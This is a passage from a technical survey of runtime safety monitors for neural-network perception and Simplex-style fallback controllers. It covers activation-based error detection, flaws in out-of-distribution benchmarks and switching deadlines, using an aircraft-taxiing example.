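The best layer to monitor depends on what the monitor should detect. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, monitoring three convolutional layers as well as the last layer before the output raised the score on images very different from the training images from 83.5% to 90.0%, but lowered it on similar images from 79.6% to 77.1%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges and colours, which similar images share with the training images. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor for laser-based object detection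 that found missed objects better with earlier layers than with the final one. Monitoring a layer close to the output, as originally advised, is therefore only a starting point, and engineers have to compare layers on the failures they need to detect.

Object detection remains much harder than the results on KITTI suggest. *FindMeIfYouCan*, a 2025 benchmark, measures what share of all unknown objects a system finds. On this benchmark, a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K found at most about 4% of them with any of a dozen established methods, several of which compare activations. Wu and colleagues' measure, by contrast, covers only objects that the detector reports. If the detector reports nothing where an unknown object stands, a monitor of this kind has no activations to check.

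Most of these monitors also check each image separately. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes formal rules for how a network's internal representations may change over time, and calls writing such rules an open challenge.

### From classes to measurements

A controller usually needs a measurement, such as an offset in metres. A network that outputs measurements performs regression, so it has no classes to group the training records by. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest treating all the training data as a single group, but they tested detection only for classification. The activation monitors in the 2025 survey were also for classification or object detection. Cheng's monitor is an exception, because the network it monitored computed waypoints for a car to follow on a race track.

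Using a single group makes the monitor less strict than using one group per class. When a classifier reports a stop sign, the activations have to match those recorded for stop signs. In a runway network with one common record, activations typical of the left edge would pass even if the network reported a position on the right. An engineer could divide the reported offsets into one-metre strips and keep a separate record for each, but each record would then contain fewer images, and the traffic-sign experiment shows that too few images per group lead to false alarms.

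The procedure also records activations only from images that the network handles correctly. A measurement is never exactly correct, so the procedure needs a criterion for which outputs to accept. With a perception contract, it can keep a training image's activations only if the network's output conforms to the contract. New activations inside the resulting box may still come from an image whose output does not conform.

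The 2023 tutorial explains that a program can verify the network's remaining layers for all activations inside a box, without defining which images show a runway. Suppose a and b are the two neurons from the box example, and the network calculates the offset as 5a − 2b metres. If a is between 0.2 and 0.6 and b is between 1.0 and 1.4, the reported offset must be between −1.8 and 1.0 metres. This holds for every image that the monitor accepts, including images from outside the operational design domain.

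Such a proof can rule out absurd outputs, but it does not bound the perception error. If the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the centreline, the error in an accepted report is between 2 and 4.8 metres, and the controller in the runway example can tolerate only 2.5. A bound on the error would have to relate the activations to the true offset, which the calculation does not include.

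## Confident errors that activation monitors accept as familiar

The guarantee that comes with an activation monitor does not relate the activations to the true offset either. Cheng states it for a monitor that tolerates changes of up to Δ in each pixel, or in each value at some earlier layer:

alarm ⇒ no training input lies within Δ of the new input

Equivalently, if some training input lies within Δ, the monitor stays silent. The converse does not hold. The monitor can stay silent when no similar training image exists, because a box also covers activations that no training image produced. Silence also does not prove that the output is right. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on possible outputs from a box, and that bound holds when the monitor is silent, but an output within it can still be wrong.

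More training data would not stop a monitor from accepting confident errors. Extra data can only enlarge the monitor's record, so it raises fewer alarms for right and wrong outputs alike. Henzinger and colleagues consider a record that has "converged", meaning that further images of the known classes no longer enlarge it. A monitor with such a record accepts every correct classification, so all its alarms are genuine. This result shows that the perception assumption A implies the condition Q that the monitor checks (A ⇒ Q), but the safety proof needs the converse, Q ⇒ A. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may belong to a different class, and they suggest running another detection method in parallel.

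### Two images with the same activations

Some errors are undetectable for any monitor that reads only one layer. To see why, divide the network at that layer. Let a(I) be the activations that image I produces there, and let r be the rest of the network, which turns them into a reported offset. The monitor is a function m of the activations, with the values "alarm" and "silent". Suppose images I₁ and I₂ show the aircraft at different offsets, y₁ and y₂, but a(I₁) = a(I₂). Then

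m(a(I₁)) = m(a(I₂)) and r(a(I₁)) = r(a(I₂))

because a function always gives the same result for the same input. The monitor raises an alarm for both images or for neither, and the network reports the same offset for both. The two perception errors therefore differ by |y₁ − y₂|, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. If the offsets are more than 5 m apart, at least one report breaks the 2.5 m error bound from the runway example, however well the rest of the network works.

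The argument holds for any monitor m, including those based on on-off patterns, boxes or Gaussians. It also holds if the monitor reads the reported offset, since that is the same for both images. The outputs are guaranteed to match only if every later calculation goes through the monitored layer. If some connections bypass that layer, the outputs could differ, but a monitor that reads only that layer would still treat the images alike.

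Nearly equal activations cause nearly the same problem. If the activations differ by η, and r changes its output by at most K metres per unit of difference, the larger of the two errors is at least (|y₁ − y₂| − Kη)/2. A monitor could in principle separate the two images, but only by rejecting activations within η of those from an ordinary image.

Suppose the runway has a seam between two strips of concrete, 3 m to the right of the centreline and parallel to it. In low sun the seam shines, the paint hardly shows, and the network encodes the seam exactly as it encodes a centreline. An aircraft directly above the seam then produces the activations of an aircraft on the centreline. Many training images produced the same activations, all with correct labels and correct outputs. The network outputs an offset of zero, the controller does not steer, and the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that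 raised an alarm here would also raise one whenever the aircraft really was on the centreline.

When an aircraft starts on the centreline, the network reports that it is 3 m too far left, so the controller moves it right, towards the seam. With k = 0.2 and a steady push of 0.1 m to the right, the offset after t steps is 3.5(1 − 0.8ᵗ), which passes the 3 m limit at step 9. Throughout the run, the activations match those of an aircraft returning to the centreline from the left. A monitor that checks for jumps in the reported offset raises no alarm either, because the error is constant.

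### Scoring monitors on the network's errors

Experiments could measure how often such errors occur, but most experiments on activation monitors test whether the monitor recognises unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject the inputs that the network gets wrong, familiar or not. They call the inputs that a network gets right its scope. The scope depends on the network as well as the data, so two networks trained on the same images need different monitors.

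Errors are also easier to define than unfamiliarity. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. We can count the errors at each step by checking the classifier's answers against the labels, but nobody can say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

For their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by telling it which images were out-of-distribution. They used two types of network and 27 test sets. A third of the sets contained unknown classes, a third had images that were too bright, blurred or coarsely pixelated, and a third had deliberate attacks. Even with unknown classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse on the other test sets. The errors it missed were wrong answers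 on ordinary images.

The percentage of errors that a monitor misses depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every image of an unknown class. If a test contains 10,000 images of each kind, the network makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect novelty detector misses the 500 on ordinary images, or 4.8%. With only 100 unknown images, the network makes 600 errors and the detector misses the same 500, or 83%. A camera on a routine taxi run takes mostly ordinary pictures, so its mix is closer to the second.

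The choice of score also affects which monitor looks best. Of six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor detected the most errors but was not the best at detecting out-of-distribution images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, scored monitors this way on a task close to the taxiing example. A small network finds the runway in images from a landing approach and draws a rectangle around it. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They tried three monitors, separately and together:

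- A position monitor checks, using other sensors, that the aircraft is inside the normal approach path.
- An image monitor checks four simple properties of the picture, including brightness and saturation.
- A box monitor checks the activations behind each detected runway, using a record of correct detections only.

The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of wrong outputs among the images that the monitor accepts.

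| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong outputs among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

When the box monitor raises no alarm, the chance of an error is 18.1%, compared with 20.2% overall. The three monitors together detect nearly half of the errors, but they also reject 39% of the correct outputs, so the outputs they accept are hardly more reliable than those accepted by the box monitor alone. Dario and colleagues conclude that false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

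The network's rectangle counted as correct only if its overlap with the true rectangle was at least 70% of the area the two covered together, so some of the errors may have been slightly misplaced rectangles. The test set also included views from outside the operational design domain.

The box monitor did much worse when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. The network was wrong on 81.6% of the noisy images. The monitor rejected 13.2% of them, made up of 4.7% where the network was wrong and 8.5% where it was right. The images it accepted were therefore wrong more often (89%) than the images it rejected (36%). One possible reason is that this monitor has nothing to check when the network finds no runway. The image monitor missed none of these errors, but only because it rejected every image.

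### Faults in the benchmarks

Some of the poor results for novelty detection are due to the test data. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) examined the standard benchmark for object detectors, which *FindMeIfYouCan* describes as the only one in general use. Its 1,852 test images are supposed to contain no objects from the known classes. Wu and colleagues searched them with a detector trained on more than 500 categories and found such objects in 104 of them.

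These objects made up about 13% of everything the tested networks detected. When a network correctly detected a car and the monitor correctly accepted it, the benchmark counted this as an error. This miscounting raised the measured share of accepted unknown objects by 9.9 percentage points for a network trained on everyday photographs and 5.6 points for one trained on street scenes.

Some of the images used to set the alarm threshold contain unlabelled objects from unknown classes. Wu and colleagues estimate that this affects 16.5% of the street scenes and 8.7% of the everyday photographs. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of detections in these images. If some of those detections are unknown objects, such as camels, mistaken for a known class, the threshold will be too loose. Unusual members of known classes, such as oddly shaped birds, also loosen it. When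 Wu and colleagues removed such outliers from the everyday photographs, the share of unknown objects that a box monitor accepted fell from 53% to 45%.

Image classification has the same problem. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets of supposedly unknown images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In three of the sets, more than half of the inspected images showed something from a known class. Such images penalise better networks. For example, a strong network detected the oranges in the background of a flying fox picture, and the benchmark counted its high confidence as a failure, while a weaker network that missed the oranges was credited for its low confidence.

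Bitterwolf and colleagues then compiled a clean set of 5,879 images, inspecting each one by hand. They also created simple synthetic images, some of which imitate what a failing camera might produce. Many monitors had difficulty with the synthetic images, including some that did well on natural photographs.

Contaminated test sets make monitors look worse than they are, but benchmarks can also make them look better. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points out that the large image collections used to pretrain networks may contain pictures similar to the "unknown" ones, which inflates the results.

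Carefully checked images can still be very hard. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators could not assign to any class. Two trained annotators examined each image, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators identified 655 images that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

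Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detection methods each. With thresholds that rejected 5% of familiar images, the best combination accepted 64.4% of the 655 unfamiliar ones. This rate is not typical, because all of these images had already misled the people who labelled them. But the classifier is wrong about all of them, and contamination cannot explain the result.

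### Errors in the training data

The Denison barb shows how a wrong label can lead a monitor to accept an error. Suppose the training set had included a similar picture, also labelled "electric ray", and the network had learned to reproduce the label. The monitor's designers would count that output as correct and add the picture's activations to the monitor's record. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor never rejects an input used to build it, so this monitor would be guaranteed to accept the mislabelled picture.

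The same could happen on the runway if a fault in the reference positioning system shifted the recorded offsets by 3 m for one afternoon. A network that learned those offsets would reproduce the error, and the monitor's record of training activations would include the activations that accompany it.

Leaving misclassified images out of the record helps only if the network misclassifies some of its training images. One of the networks in the study by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images often lie far from the rest of their class, so a few of them can enlarge a box considerably. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors detected from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were genuine fell very slightly but still rounded to 68%, so nearly a third of the alarms were false with or without this change.

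### Records that are too loose

The two-neuron box from the earlier example accepts the activations (0.6, 1.0), although neither training image produced that combination. If the reported offset is 5a − 2b metres, where a and b are the first and second activations, the training images give −1.0 m and 0.2 m, while a new image at this corner of the box gives 1.0 m.

With a tighter record, the monitor would reject that image but also more correct outputs. In the 2018 test with handwritten digits, the strictest setting detected the most errors but raised false alarms from 0.4% to 6.9%. Even at that setting, 31% of the errors had the same on-off pattern as a correctly classified training image of the reported class.

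Henzinger and colleagues tested the opposite adjustment on digits, with five known and five unknown classes. Enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate the false alarms, but it can only increase the number of unknown digits the monitor accepts.

Tightening the record of accepted activations cannot make the monitor reject the runway seam, because the seam produces the same activations as a correct training image. The monitor would accept it even if the record contained only the training activations.

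### Features lost inside the network

A ReLU neuron with weights of 0.5 and −1 outputs zero for both the input (0.2, 0.5) and the input (0, 1), so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases from this neuron. Other neurons may preserve the difference, but training does not particularly encourage this unless it helps with the task.

Wu and colleagues describe a possible real example. A detector trained on everyday photographs kept detecting birds in pictures of trees without birds. Maps of its activations showed that it was responding to the foliage, probably because the birds in its training images often sat among leaves. A monitor that compares those activations with ones recorded from images of real birds in trees may find a close match. The maps show only where the network responds strongly, so they do not prove that its activations were the same in both cases.

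Monitoring several layers can help if an earlier layer still distinguishes an unfamiliar image from familiar ones. If two images produce the same activations at one layer, and later layers depend only on that layer, the images also match at every later layer, so monitoring those adds nothing. In Henzinger and colleagues' tests on digits, monitoring three layers together detected more unknown digits than monitoring any single layer when the network was trained on only a few classes. When it was trained on many, monitoring the last of the three was accurate enough by itself.

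Each added layer can cause more false alarms. If three layers each rejected 2% of ordinary images independently, the combined monitor would reject 5.9%. In the digit tests, most of the additional alarms were genuine, but half or more of the test digits were unknown in the cases where extra layers helped most. On a runway, layers near the input may also respond to shadows and tyre marks that don't affect the reported offset. No layer can recover detail lost before the image reaches the network. Katz and colleagues, for example, shrink their runway images to 8 by 16 pixels, which might be too coarse to distinguish a seam from a painted line.

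Training on known errors changes the activations themselves. Wu and colleagues took about 2,000 pictures of objects that resembled the known classes and trained detectors to treat them as background. They then counted false detections in two new sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with very different objects or none at all. For a detector trained on street scenes, the results were:

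| Detector | Similar objects | Very different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 701 | 666 |
| Original with monitor | 363 | 371 |
| Retrained | 133 | 85 |
| Retrained with monitor | 80 | 47 |

Retraining alone removed more false detections than adding a monitor to the original detector. Because retraining raises no alarms, its drawbacks have to be measured by how well the detector still finds real objects. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by about one percentage point after retraining. Performance on small or partly hidden objects hardly changed, although the original detector was already poor at finding them. The monitor, which compares activations with the nearest training examples, rejects the usual 5% or so of detections of known objects.

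The method also works for a specific, known mistake. A detector trained on street scenes mistook horses for pedestrians more than 1,000 times in a set of horse pictures. After Wu and colleagues retrained it with 100 such pictures, the number of errors fell to roughly 300. The errors nearly disappeared on the pictures used for retraining, but improvement on the others levelled off.

Engineers could correct the network's error at the runway seam only after someone had noticed the seam. They would have to collect images of it in low sun and train the network on the correct offsets. They would then have to rebuild the monitor's record, because retraining also changes the activations for ordinary images.

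### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can look for errors that the training data would never reveal. If an altered image produces the activations of a different, ordinary scene, the network's output is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, for the same reason as with the seam. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker may not need to alter any pixels, because some unfamiliar objects already cause confident false detections.

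Making a monitor more tolerant of harmless changes also makes it more tolerant of malicious ones. Cheng's robust monitor had fewer false alarms on the race track because it ignores small changes in daylight. But it is also guaranteed to raise no alarm for any change of up to Δ, including one an attacker chose to make the output wrong. A smaller Δ gives the attacker fewer changes to choose from but causes more false alarms when the light changes.

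## Switching to a fallback controller in time

When a monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft is still rolling, and its last few steering commands may already have been wrong. The fallback has to take over while there is enough runway left to recover. Engineers solved a version of this problem in the 1990s for machines whose position was known.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture began as a way to replace control software in a running plant. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on a process for making semiconductors. A new, unverified controller runs the plant while a simple, verified one stands by, and a decision module switches to the simple one if the new one is about to cause trouble. (ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, calls the simple controller the recovery function.)

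Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. A checker tests whether the fast program's list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it instead.

There is often no way to check whether a command to a moving machine is correct. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still cope with the state the command leads to. If it could, the machine may carry out the command, even a bad one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

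The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. In general, the recoverable set is an invariant set for the loop with the fallback in control. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) bases its definition of safety on this set, so the normal controller needs no invariant set of its own.

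A state can be safe but unrecoverable, as when a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in radio networks, therefore uses three nested sets. The monitor raises no alarm in the innermost set, the fallback can recover from anywhere in the middle one, and the outermost contains all safe states. If the monitor first raises an alarm outside the middle set, the fallback can no longer recover.

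The fallback must also be proven to work, but Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that the original papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. The proof is difficult because it must cover unlimited time, and errors in the computed reachable sets accumulate. Their method starts with a small recoverable set and enlarges it during operation. When the unverified controller is about to take the system out of this set, the fallback takes over, and a program tries to prove that the fallback would also have been safe from the states ahead. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the set.

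### A dangerous state and a doubtful estimate

In a classic Simplex system, the decision module receives the true state and switches to the fallback controller when the next command could take the machine out of the recoverable set. It can check this by simulating one step ahead or by computing every state reachable in that step. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) computed the reachable states of a small racing car over a short time horizon, and their system switched whenever the reachable region touched an obstacle.

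A perception alarm means that the estimate is in doubt. The aircraft could be on the centreline or a metre from the grass when the alarm goes off, so the fallback must be safe from every position the aircraft could have reached by then, and it cannot use the reported offset to steer.

One trigger cannot replace the other. Suppose a decision module switches when the reported offset exceeds 2.5 m. If the network suddenly reports every position 4 m too far to the right, an aircraft on the centreline appears to be 4 m off, and the module switches at once, but only because the error happens to push the reported offset past the threshold. If the error instead grows from zero by 0.4 m per step, with no wind, the controller keeps correcting and the reported offset never exceeds 2 m. The module therefore doesn't switch, even though the aircraft moves steadily left, and its true offset passes 2.5 m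 at step 11 and the 3 m limit at step 13.

At step 7 of the same run, the error exceeds the 2.5 m that the controller can tolerate, while the aircraft is only 1.2 m from the centreline. A perception alarm at that step would leave three steps for the handover.

### Working out the deadline

In the one-variable runway example, the switch must also allow for sideways drift while the aircraft stops. If the fallback brakes at 2.2 m/s² from 5 m/s, the aircraft rolls 5²/(2 × 2.2) = 5.7 m. With its nose pointing 5 degrees outward, it drifts 5.7 × sin 5° = 0.5 m. The limit is 3 m, so the fallback must take over by a true offset of 2.5 m.

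The first row of the table shows the aircraft's true distances from the centreline in the earlier run, under a constant 4 m error. The other two rows add the worst push, 0.1 m per step in the direction the aircraft is already moving.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the centreline, no push (m) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.95 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| From the centreline, worst push (m) | 0 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 2.20 | 2.66 | 3.03 |
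| From 1.5 m to the left, worst push (m) | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.58 | 2.96 | 3.27 | 3.52 |

The handover can wait four steps if the aircraft starts on the centreline and nothing pushes it. If the aircraft starts at the edge of the 1.5 m interval that the proof guarantees in normal operation, the handover can wait only one step, because at step 2 the aircraft is 8 cm too far out.

The time from the first bad image to the first braking command must fit into that one step, which lasts one second in the taxiing benchmark, where the steering changes once a second. Suppose processing an image takes 0.1 seconds, switching controllers takes another 0.1, and the monitor suppresses false alarms by voting, so that it triggers a switch only after three images in a row look wrong. With ten images per second, voting adds 0.2 seconds, for a total of 0.4. With one image per second, it adds 2 seconds, so the fallback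 takes over at step 3. The aircraft is then 2.96 m from the centreline and may come to rest at 3.46 m.

Voting is tempting all the same. If 1% of ordinary images cause a false alarm, independently of each other, a monitor that checks one image per second raises one about every 100 seconds. Requiring two in a row stretches this to nearly three hours, at the cost of one step. (Successive images are seldom independent, so the real gain is smaller.)

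An engineer can buy time by keeping the aircraft closer to the centreline in normal operation, but this requires a more accurate network. For the same 4 m fault and the worst push, the limits are:

| Steps before the fallback takes over | Largest offset in normal operation | Largest perception error in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 1 | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 1.37 m | 0.87 m |
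| 3 | 0.59 m | 0.09 m |

No network accuracy allows a fourth step, because the worst push takes the aircraft too far even from the centreline.

These deadlines assume an error of 4 m, but the proof doesn't limit the error once it exceeds its bound. An error of 8 m would leave one step from the centreline, even without a push. Limiting the steering solves this. If no command can move the aircraft sideways by more than 0.8 m, the aircraft moves at most 0.9 m per step, whatever the network outputs. That leaves two steps from the centreline and one from the 1.5 m edge. The limit doesn't affect normal operation, where an error of up to 1 m never calls for a correction of more than 0.5 m.

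The recoverable set can also shrink. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a machine moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Rain on the runway is a milder case. If it halves the braking force, the drift doubles to 1 m and the fallback must take over by 2 m. The same rain may also have ruined the perception estimates.

### What three newer designs prove

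Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex for systems in which a neural network acts as the controller. It keeps the classic guarantee that the machine never leaves the recoverable set, whatever the network commands. While the fallback is in control, a program retrains the network by simulating what its commands would have done and penalising the unrecoverable ones. In a test with an inverted pendulum, networks trained this way gave no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs, whereas networks that had learned from the fallback's substitute commands gave at least one in every run.

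All of this assumes that both controllers have access to the full state. Phan and colleagues note that a system can typically reconstruct a partly hidden state from past states and actions, but that the reconstruction is prone to error. On the runway, the program would have to check the network's commands using the same offset that is in doubt.

Black-Box Simplex does without a verified fallback. In the design by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, the decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has checked to be safe forever, with the last command repeated indefinitely. At each step:

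1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The second controller, also unverified, extends it into a complete sequence.
3. The decision module checks that sequence against a model of the machine.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the stored sequence.

The short proof is that the system starts with a safe sequence and only replaces it with another safe one, so it always has one to follow, even if both controllers produce nonsense. A second theorem shows that the main controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible.

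The check needs the current state and an accurate model, but the aircraft can carry out the stored commands without further measurements. If the position estimate was right when the module checked the stored sequence, that sequence stays safe after the camera fails. But the module would not reliably switch to it, because a wrong position estimate can make a dangerous new sequence pass the check.

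Sinha and colleagues' fallback-safe model predictive control adds the missing perception alarm. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. This version makes a normal plan and a fallback plan at once, and both must start with the same command. The fallback plan may use only measurements that remain reliable without the camera. It must keep the aircraft within its limits for every permitted perception error and disturbance, and end in a recovery set, a set of states where a simple policy can keep the aircraft safe without the camera.

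When the monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft follows the fallback plan from the previous step, which does not depend on the newest estimate. The safety theorem therefore requires the error to stay within its bound until the alarm. If the monitor is one step late, the stored plan starts from a bad estimate. The theorem also assumes that the remaining measurements are always exact, the disturbances are bounded, and a valid pair of plans exists at the start.

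With a calibrated monitor, the result becomes a probability. The system stays within its limits for the whole run with a probability of at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − s

where δ is the chosen risk and N the number of calibration runs in which perception failed. The last term, s, measures how much failures in service differ from those in calibration, and is zero if the conditions and the controller are the same. A total risk of 5% then requires at least 20 recorded failures. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time.

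Sinha and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 100 simulated taxi runs and tested it on 900 more. With the risk set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that ended in an emergency stop would otherwise have failed. The rest would have stayed on the runway anyway, although the perception error may well have exceeded its bound in some of them.

### Two trials with learned controllers

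Two 2025 studies show how such a switch works in practice, but both used the neural network as the controller and neither tested a perception alarm.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pendulum that a motor balances upright and a rover that drives down a corridor. The pendulum's monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and its control loop every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, so the monitor also checks whether the network's output has arrived on time. After a hard push, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pendulum.

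The monitor checked only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking one step ahead. They omitted that check because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. The omission caused no problem in their experiments.

The rover's fallback used only a laser scanner, which measured distances ten times a second. At its top speed of 3 m/s, the rover travelled 0.3 m between scans. The fallback limited the speed in two outer zones around obstacles and stopped the rover in the innermost one. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within 0.1 seconds. The side zones were small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide.

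Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They estimated the recoverable set from nearly 1.2 million short simulations of the fallback, in which the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from any state in the set. The robot can move 0.05 m in one control period, so they set the switch at 0.631 m. They tested a fully trained network and one whose training they had cut short to make it unsafe. On a square track with sharp corners, the results were:

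| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Poorly trained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Fully trained network with switch | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Poorly trained network with switch | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The switch kept the robot within the 1 m limit with both networks. But the robot strayed up to 0.936 m, more than the maximum of 0.681 m predicted from simulations, because the simulations had not covered such sharp corners. A recoverable set estimated from samples can be inaccurate in conditions the samples don't cover.

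On this track the robot would also have done better without the network, because the fallback alone was about as fast and stayed closer to the path. On a gentler, curved track, the fully trained network was about 9% faster than the fallback, which rarely had to take over.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a follow-up by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), uses several fallback controllers and computes the recoverable set during operation to suit the situation. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and they also tested it on a real robot.

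### Returning control to the network

The robot drove slowly on the square track largely because of the rule for switching back. If a system returns control as soon as the state is recoverable again, it may switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Jäger and colleagues therefore kept the fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in their simulations. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers 6.2 m in that time, and the straights were only 7.5 or 10 m long.

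Nesti and colleagues used two thresholds to decide when to switch controllers. They rated the pendulum's state from 0 (balanced) to 1 (the edge of the estimated recoverable set). The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control to the network below 0.1. Neural Simplex can simulate the next few steps with the network in control, and return control only if the simulation doesn't trigger another switch to the fallback.

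These rules all require a trustworthy state. After a perception alarm, the system also needs evidence that perception works again, and the monitor's silence is weak evidence. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline with the 4 m error and no wind, and every alarm comes after one bad command. Each stop adds 0.5 m of drift, the monitor falls silent while the aircraft stands still, and the network takes over again:

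- The first bad command moves the aircraft 0.8 m to the left, and it stops at 1.3 m.
- The second takes it to 1.84 m, and it stops at 2.34 m.
- The third takes it to 2.67 m, which is beyond the recoverable set, and it stops at 3.17 m.

Each alarm was equally prompt, but the aircraft started farther from the centreline each time. A safer rule would return control only within 2 m of the centreline, where the fallback can wait one step even with the worst push. But braking does not bring the aircraft back towards the centre, and the camera cannot confirm where it stopped, so a person or another sensor has to establish its position first. The framework of Sinha and colleagues avoids the problem by never returning control, and the rover stays stopped after an emergency stop until a person acknowledges it.

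### When stopping is dangerous

Some machines cannot use stopping as a fallback. For a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not intersect, which gives people time to intervene. In the landing simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone that loses the use of its camera climbs into open space, while one without a fallback plan crashes into the ground.

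In one example, a delivery drone must always have a safe landing place within reach. When it comes to a road, it slows down and stays close enough to the near side to land there until it finds a plan that reaches the far side. Another version of the drone looked for a landing place only after its camera had failed, and it came down on the road.

Stopping can also leave a machine stranded. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) designed a rover that must never run out of power, so its fallback drives back to the last charging station. The route planner and the steering have to switch to their fallbacks together, because only the steering fallback guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. Such a fallback still has to navigate, so it would be of little use after a perception alarm unless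 it had its own sensors.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* goes further and argues that no fixed set of fallbacks is adequate.

That 2025 paper presents FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to generate new fallbacks while the robot is moving. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), FORTRESS treats a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. This check is much weaker than proving a recovery set invariant, because it gives no protection against failures that nobody has listed.

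Other recent systems combine several fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) starts with a braking manoeuvre that engineers checked in advance, then tries reversing to an earlier state, then searches more widely for a plan, and finally calls a human operator. It recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system, instead looks first for a recovery manoeuvre that passes its safety check and brakes if it finds none, though the braking does not have to pass the check.

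Braking keeps the aircraft on the runway, which is all the 3 m limit requires. But if another aircraft is about to land there, the stopped one is in its way.

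## Independent perception channels as monitors and fallbacks

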